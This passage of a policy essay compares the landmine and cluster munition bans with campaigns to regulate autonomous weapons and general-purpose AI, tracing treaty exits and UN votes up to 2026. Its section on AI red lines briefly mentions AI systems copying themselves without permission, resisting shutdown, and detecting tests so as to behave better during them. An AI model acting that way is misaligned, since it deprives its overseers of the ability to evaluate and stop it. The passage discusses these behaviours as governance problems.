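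Something similar happened in South Korea. The conglomerate Hanwha, which wanted European investors for its solar power business, moved its cluster munitions into a separate company in 2020 and gave up control of it. South Korea's defence ministry confirmed that a contractor was still making the weapon in 2024. Disinvestment persuaded Hanwha to leave the trade but did not reduce it. It has even less influence on state-owned producers in China, Russia and North Korea, which do not need European investors.

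National law works better where it applies. France prohibits any promotion of cluster munitions. When Indian and South Korean exhibitors displayed them at a Paris arms fair in June 2024, Amnesty International's French branch alerted the organisers, who closed the stands.

### Why Textron stopped

Textron announced at the end of August 2016 that it would stop making the CBU-105, a cluster bomb that released 40 small warheads, each designed to find a vehicle by its heat. Textron was the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, so campaigners counted its exit as a victory.

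Textron had strong commercial reasons to stop making cluster munitions. The United States had last budgeted money for new ones in 2007, which left the company dependent on foreign buyers. Saudi Arabia, an important buyer, used Textron's bomb in Yemen from 2015. Human Rights Watch found warheads there that had failed to explode, although Textron advertised a failure rate below 1 percent. In May 2016 the White House reportedly stopped further deliveries to the Saudis. Textron told investors that it needed approval from both the administration and Congress to sell the weapon abroad, and that the political environment had made approval hard to get.

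Exclusion by investors explains the timing less well. Norway's fund had excluded Textron since the beginning of 2009, and PAX had been naming the company for almost as long. Quakers and other activists had also protested outside its headquarters in Providence, Rhode Island. Textron kept making the bomb despite this pressure, and stopped about three months after the Saudi deliveries ended. So the loss of customers was probably the decisive cause, with investors' disapproval making the business less worth defending.

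Stigma may still help explain why the deliveries stopped. In the summer of 2016 Washington was selling Saudi Arabia other bombs, which were killing far more civilians in Yemen, but it had halted deliveries of cluster munitions, which more than a hundred governments had renounced. That June, a House proposal to ban cluster munition sales to the Saudis failed by only 12 votes. On this reading, the treaty affected an American company through American politicians, although the United States had never signed it.

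The change did not last in the US government. In November 2017 the Pentagon dropped a plan to give up its older, less reliable cluster munitions by the end of 2018. Textron had stopped making cluster munitions, but the army still had its old ones when Ukraine asked for them.

### Mines and cluster munitions in Ukraine

Russia has joined neither treaty and has used both weapons throughout Ukraine since February 2022. Any restraint it had shown as a non-member around 2012 did not last once it was fighting a large war.

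Ukraine is the harder test because it belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty. When Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine still had over three million antipersonnel mines, more than a decade after its deadline for destroying them. Campaigners have since found growing signs that it uses such mines. In July 2025 Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war. The treaty has no provision for suspension. It prohibits use "under any circumstances", and a member that gives notice to withdraw during a war remains a member until the war ends. Landmine Monitor therefore calls the suspension unlawful (UN News, 2025).

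A government that thought the mine ban meant nothing could have laid mines and denied it. Ukraine instead looked for a legal argument, though a poor one, and drew some criticism for it. This shows only limited respect for the ban, because its drafters expected governments to want mines most when an enemy was invading and wrote it to hold then.

Neither Ukraine nor the United States, its supplier, had joined the ban on cluster munitions. In February 2022, the White House press secretary said that Russian use of the weapons, if confirmed, would potentially be a war crime. Between July 2023 and October 2024, the United States announced seven transfers of them to Ukraine. President Biden had to use a waiver because American law allowed exports only of types that fail less than 1 percent of the time. Officials told reporters that the artillery shells had a failure rate below 2.35 percent, based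 on tests they kept secret. Historical figures for the same bomblets range from 6 to 14 percent.

These assurances suggest that sending the weapon was embarrassing in 2023, but there was less sign of embarrassment by 2025. That December the United States joined Russia in voting against the UN's annual resolution supporting the treaty, the first time it had done so. The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) background paper gives the result as 131 in favour, 2 against and 41 abstaining, compared with 148, 1 and 36 two years earlier. In August 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a plan to move nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine.

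Members of the treaty have not used cluster munitions in the war in Ukraine, but some have been less careful to avoid helping those who do. Many of the American shells came from a depot in Germany, and the plan for the Turkish stock involves Bulgarian companies. Both countries are members. Norway and the Holy See have long argued that members must not let the weapon cross their territory, but governments that want Ukraine to win have preferred not to insist on this.

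### Leaving the treaties

In March 2025, Lithuania withdrew from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, becoming the first state to leave a treaty banning a whole class of weapons. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls these the most exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five governments gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as the reason.

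The obvious interpretation is that the norm failed when it became difficult to follow. Lithuania had never used, made or owned cluster munitions, so it gave up no weapons by joining the treaty. It sponsored the first UN resolution supporting the treaty in 2015. When its generals decided that they might need the weapon, it left within months, explaining that it wanted "a full spectrum of defensive tools, including cluster munitions". Downs and colleagues would expect this of a commitment that had required little. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had been unwilling to join the cluster munitions treaty at all.

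The way these states left can also be read as a sign that they still took the bans seriously. Each gave the required six months' notice and waited for it to expire, and none is known to have laid mines while still a member. Lithuania's notice of withdrawal from the cluster munitions convention gave seven reasons and promised to go on protecting civilians under the laws of war. A review by the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026), prepared for the members' conference that September, treats Lithuania's exit as a sovereign right under the treaty's own terms. More than 47 states nevertheless expressed concern or regret, and Lithuania did not attend the members' meeting that opened four days after it gave notice.

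By following the withdrawal procedure, these states showed respect for treaties in general more than stigma against mines. They are small countries that depend on international law to be taken seriously, and they would probably give proper notice before leaving a fisheries agreement too. A six-month delay is also easy to accept for a state that is not yet at war. Their ministers argued in public that mines would save their soldiers' lives, and won large majorities in parliament. If mines still carried a strong stigma, one would expect ministers to be reluctant to defend them. In Price's terms, the burden of proof had shifted back to the weapon's critics.

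The damage to the treaties is so far regional. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in both, although its border is much shorter than Finland's and it takes more pride in the bans. Lebanon joined the Mine Ban Treaty in May 2026, during a crisis, and Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) presented this as an example to others. Lebanon's decision offsets the damage less than it seems to, because for decades the Lebanese have mostly been the victims of mines that others laid, and their army had no plan that depended on mines. Vanuatu joined the cluster munitions treaty in September 2025. The Mine Ban Treaty still has 162 members, and the great majority have shown no sign of leaving.

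The mine ban treaty still makes it harder for countries to use mines after they leave, because they have to replace the stocks they destroyed. Finland's army had mines in its depots in 2011, but it destroyed about a million to comply with the treaty, finishing in 2015, and now has to buy or make new ones. Poland has announced that it will start manufacturing them again. Rebuilding a stock takes years and money, and it happens in public, where voters and allies can object.

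## Do the conditions that helped the weapons bans hold for AI?

Landmines and cluster munitions were relatively easy to campaign against. Scholars explain the bans on them partly by the campaigners' tactics and partly by features of the weapons and the politics around them. Autonomous weapons share some of those features, but fewer apply to general-purpose AI, meaning models like the ones behind ChatGPT that can do many different tasks.

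### Six conditions

There is no agreed list of these conditions, but six recur in the work of Price, Borrie, Keck and Sikkink, and the lawyers who took part in the talks. The victims were visible, because a surgeon could photograph an injured leg and identify exactly what had caused the injury. The weapon was an object that a treaty could define and an inspector could count. Its military value was modest, or at least armies struggled to prove otherwise. Outsiders could detect its use, since mines and bomblets stay in the ground for years and often carry the maker's markings. Middle-sized states such as Canada and Norway were willing to go ahead without the great powers. Finally, the campaigns made a single clear demand for a ban.

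| Condition | Landmines | Autonomous weapons | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Yes | Hard to identify | For some uses, such as chatbots for children |
| Definable object | Yes, after argument over the wording | Partly | Poorly |
| Modest military value | Yes | No | No, and it has great commercial value too |
| Use that outsiders can detect | Yes | Seldom | Large data centres, yes; what they run, no |
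| Willing middle-sized states | Yes | Yes, but still inside the UN talks | Some, but the leading developers are elsewhere |
| One clear demand | Yes | Partly | No |

### The campaign against killer robots

Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. Several of its founders, including Jody Williams, had campaigned against landmines, and they wanted a ban before armies started using the weapons. Governments took up the subject in Geneva the next year under the 1980 convention on conventional weapons, where any member can block a decision. By late 2019, according to the Arms Control Association, the members had endorsed guiding principles, including one that humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, and 30 states had explicitly supported a ban by treaty. The campaign is in its fourteenth year without a treaty, whereas the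 landmine campaign had a signed one about five years after its launch.

The campaign against autonomous weapons has never had a witness like the landmine survivor Tun Channareth. In 2021 UN investigators reported that a drone used in Libya could attack without a data link to its operator. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* called this a clear sign that such weapons were coming into use, but the investigators did not establish whether the drone had killed anyone. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike on their own have since appeared in a few conflicts, though not widely. A drone's wreckage doesn't usually show whether a person or a program chose the target, so doctors and journalists can't easily tell whom autonomous weapons have hurt.

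Campaigners have partly made up for this with fiction. *Slaughterbots*, a short film that Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute released in 2017, shows swarms of tiny drones hunting down students selected by software. It reached millions of viewers, but it is less useful in a negotiation because diplomats can dismiss a film much more easily than they can dismiss a survivor.

The lack of known victims matters particularly for religious bodies, because the churches' most distinctive contribution on landmines came from working among the injured. They cannot yet do similar work on autonomous weapons. That may change if the weapons spread, which the campaign set out to prevent. Religious leaders can still support a ban publicly, and in 2014 PAX, a member of the campaign, helped gather the signatures of more than 70 of them for a declaration in favour of one.

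### Defining an autonomous weapon

An anti-personnel mine is a crude autonomous weapon, since it attacks whoever steps on it without a further human decision. The Mine Ban Treaty could define mines by what sets them off, but autonomy is much harder to define in terms governments will accept. Warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles since about 1980, and hardly anybody wants to ban them. A software change may also be enough to let a drone that requires its operator's approval to attack do so without it.

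The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued in 2021 that the campaign against autonomous weapons had modelled itself too closely on the earlier bans. They saw autonomy as a feature that many weapons can have, not a category of weapon, and recommended that campaigners concentrate on rules about human control. This seems right, and the campaign has moved that way, but such rules are harder to explain to the public than a ban and even harder to check.

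The Red Cross took a middle course. It did not call for new law on autonomous weapons until May 2021, eight years after the campaign against them began, whereas it had joined the call for a landmine ban within about sixteen months. According to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), it wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and those that target people. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told a conference in Vienna in 2024 that strict limits should apply to the design and use of all other autonomous weapons, according to the ICRC's text of the speech.

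Armies would probably give up unpredictable weapons willingly, because commanders don't want a weapon that might attack their own side. Such a ban might therefore change little, as Downs and colleagues argued about promises that are easy to keep. A ban on machines that target people would require more of armies. It is also the closest the campaign has to one clear demand, and it resembles the landmine ban closely enough for voters to understand.

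In September 2026 the 128 members of the 1980 convention agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the agreement a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. But a definition doesn't help anyone detect a breach. A government accused of letting its drones choose their own targets can reply that an operator approved each attack, and the evidence needed to check that claim is on the government's own computers.

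Autonomous weapons differ from landmines most in their military value. Armies in Ukraine constantly jam each other's radio signals, and a drone that can finish its attack without an operator still works when it loses contact. The Red Cross was able to commission a retired brigadier to show that mines had rarely decided a battle, but it would have trouble finding one to say the same about drones. The five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty over fear of Russia would be especially reluctant to give up autonomous drones, which might help a small army hold off a large one.

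### The votes in New York and the 2026 deadline

The UN General Assembly has no veto, so its votes give a better idea of what most governments want. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023. Egypt's delegate told the committee that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Governments have voted on the subject every year since.

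| Year | First Committee: for, against, abstaining | Full Assembly: for, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The majority is large, but it was large from the start, and none of these resolutions obliges any state to give up a weapon. The 2024 text led to talks in New York that were open to all states for the first time (Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024)). In the 2025 text, states asked the Geneva experts to finish their work with a view to future negotiations.

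The United States voted for the resolutions in 2023 and 2024 but against the one in 2025. The majority in favour is far above Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of a third of all states, but the United States is a critical state and has moved away from that majority, whereas Britain and France moved towards the landmine ban.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had called these weapons "morally repugnant" and "politically unacceptable". In October 2023 he and Spoljaric asked governments to start negotiating a binding treaty and to finish by 2026 (Global Issues, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). When they appealed again on 25 August 2026, they could only ask for negotiations to begin. They warned that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target humans autonomously, and described the convention's review conference that November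 as the clearest path to a treaty.

### The review conference of November 2026

At their previous review conference, in December 2021, the convention's members agreed only to keep talking. Fortune (2021) listed the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the states opposed to binding limits. This time Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Four of the seven had belonged to the core group that produced the cluster munitions treaty. The Holy See had also belonged to that group but was not among the seven, although Pope Leo had asked governments three weeks earlier to use the conference to move towards a ban.

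*UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) reports that 98 states supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to the campaign's count. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already covered autonomous weapons.

The best account of what happened next is Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. According to Løvold, a clear majority began the week in favour of negotiating a protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening every important part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark wording that delegates still dispute. On Friday the chair's text offered a "framework protocol", a term few people seemed to understand. This became a protocol, then an instrument that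 would presumably be a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres asked the delegates for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in his message at the start of the week. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had gone. Government experts will now work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and member states will then decide whether it should be binding.

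The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called this a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Including the word "negotiate" might not have helped much, since the convention's 2007 promise to negotiate on cluster munitions produced no agreement. Losing the phrase about prohibitions probably matters more, because without it the experts can spend two years restating existing law.

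*'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026) reports that Reuters found observers and former military officials who thought states should consider a process outside the convention. Norway had offered to start such a process for cluster munitions, but the reports of the last day in Geneva mention no government that made a similar offer.

Supporters of such a move can point to 98 governments open to negotiating, about twice as many as backed a landmine ban when Canada proposed its treaty. But being open to negotiating is a weaker commitment than supporting a ban, and many of the 98 depend on the United States for weapons or protection. A treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would also leave out much of the world's work on autonomous weapons. The landmine treaty lacked the great powers too, but dozens of its members had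 made mines, so there was still a lot of production for it to stop.

### Blinding lasers

Campaigners often point out that the convention has already banned one weapon, the blinding laser, before armies used it widely. Several countries were developing such lasers in the 1980s. Sweden and Switzerland raised the problem in 1986, and the Red Cross brought together experts on lasers, eye injuries and the law. In 1995 Human Rights Watch publicised American programmes, and a Chinese company was offering a portable laser for sale. The Pentagon changed its policy on blinding lasers that September. A month later, in Vienna, the convention's members adopted a protocol against using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently.

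The protocol seems to have worked, as no army is known to have used such lasers on any scale since. It required neither a large public campaign nor a breakaway conference. It also did not require large numbers of victims, perhaps because anyone can imagine going blind. So not all six conditions are necessary.

There are good reasons to doubt that the precedent of the ban on blinding lasers extends to autonomous weapons. Armies gave up little. They kept the lasers that measure distances, guide bombs and disable an enemy's sensors, and the protocol doesn't cover blindness that happens as a side effect of using them. A soldier close enough to aim a laser at someone's eyes could generally shoot instead. Blinding lasers had no civilian market, and stopping work on them held back nothing else that armies wanted. But autonomy improves whenever the software for delivery drones or self-driving cars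 improves, and an army that gave it up would lose something it already uses.

Consensus on banning blinding laser weapons worked in 1995 because the United States had decided before the conference opened that it could do without them. In 2026 neither the United States nor Russia had made that decision about autonomous weapons.

The laser ban is more useful as a model for drafting because it prohibits only laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind, not lasers in general. A rule against weapons designed to find and attack people without human approval could work the same way, though armies would have to give up much more.

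### What an AI red line would forbid

The same drafting problem is harder for general-purpose AI. The Global Call for AI Red Lines is the best-known attempt to solve it. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Three non-profit groups organised it: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. More than 200 prominent people signed, including ten Nobel laureates and several employees of leading AI companies. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that AI must never cross and on ways to enforce them. In early December 2026 there was no sign of such an agreement.

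The call has a deadline, which the Rome Call lacks, but it leaves governments to choose the red lines. Its organisers suggest examples, some of which would be much easier to write rules for than others. Some examples forbid a particular use of AI. One is giving AI control over the launch of nuclear weapons, which a government either does or doesn't do, and several nuclear powers have already said they will not. Another is passing off a machine as a human being, which laws in the EU and California already restrict.

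Other examples concern what an AI system can do, such as copying itself to other computers without permission or continuing to run when its operators try to shut it down. A manufacturer knows from the drawings that a mine will explode when someone steps on it. But an AI model that is generally skilled at using computers may be able to copy itself even if nobody designed it to. The developer finds this out by testing the finished model, so a company could cross such a line by accident.

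A workable rule would therefore have to forbid some human act, such as releasing a model that fails a specified test. Somebody would have to write and update the test, and some models can detect tests and may behave better during them. Another option is to limit the computing power a developer may use to train one model, which can be counted, as mines can. The EU's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to decide which models face extra duties. But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing, so any fixed limit will allow stronger models each year.

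The Future of Life Institute made a simpler demand in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Paolo Benanti signed, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would outperform all humans at nearly everything, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The demand is short enough to fit on a placard, as the demand to ban landmines was. But nobody can say beforehand which training run would produce a superintelligence, so an inspector would not know what to look for.

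The conditions hold best for one narrow use of general-purpose AI, chatbots that act as companions for children. In September 2025, parents whose teenage children had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots testified to the US Senate. The following month, California passed a law requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide. The victims were identifiable, the product was easy to describe, and the parents knew what they wanted. Religious bodies have a long-standing interest in protecting children and might do better to start with rules like this one than with superintelligence.

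### Few developers, high stakes

One argument for optimism is that few organisations would have to change, whereas dozens of countries once made mines. The most capable AI models come from three American companies, with a handful of other American and Chinese companies close behind. Training such a model takes many thousands of advanced chips. A single Taiwanese company makes most of these chips, using machines that only one Dutch company can supply. The data centres can use as much electricity as a city and are visible from space. Inspectors would have dozens of sites to visit, while mines lay scattered across whole countries.

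Middle-sized states also have leverage over AI companies that they never had over the Pentagon. The companies want European customers, so they have to follow European law there even if Washington objects. They also recruit from a small pool of engineers, some of whom care a great deal about safety, and sell to a public that can switch to competitors. On this view, AI should be easier to govern than landmines were.

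The opposing argument is that AI is worth far more than landmines were. A mine cost a few dollars, and few companies depended on making them. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and the American and Chinese governments both regard it as essential to their economic and military power. Such high stakes make a deep agreement hard to hold, as Downs and colleagues' model would predict. If two rivals agreed to slow down, one could secretly carry on and gain a lead that the other never closes. An agreement would need much stronger checks than the landmine treaty's annual reports, and satellite images of a data centre can't show whether its computers are training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers.

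AI is also hard to stigmatise. Campaigners could present mines as a weapon that mostly maimed farmers, and mines had no household use. People who use AI every day, for example to help their children with homework, may be willing to condemn a particular use of it, but they are unlikely to feel disgust at the technology as a whole.

The small number of developers is both a help and an obstacle. A treaty on the most advanced AI without the United States and China would apply to almost none of the companies that build it. European law applies to those companies when they sell a product in Europe, but not when they use an unreleased model in their own laboratories. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can copy and run it. Nobody can then recall every copy, so publishing a model is harder to reverse than laying a minefield, which deminers can eventually clear.
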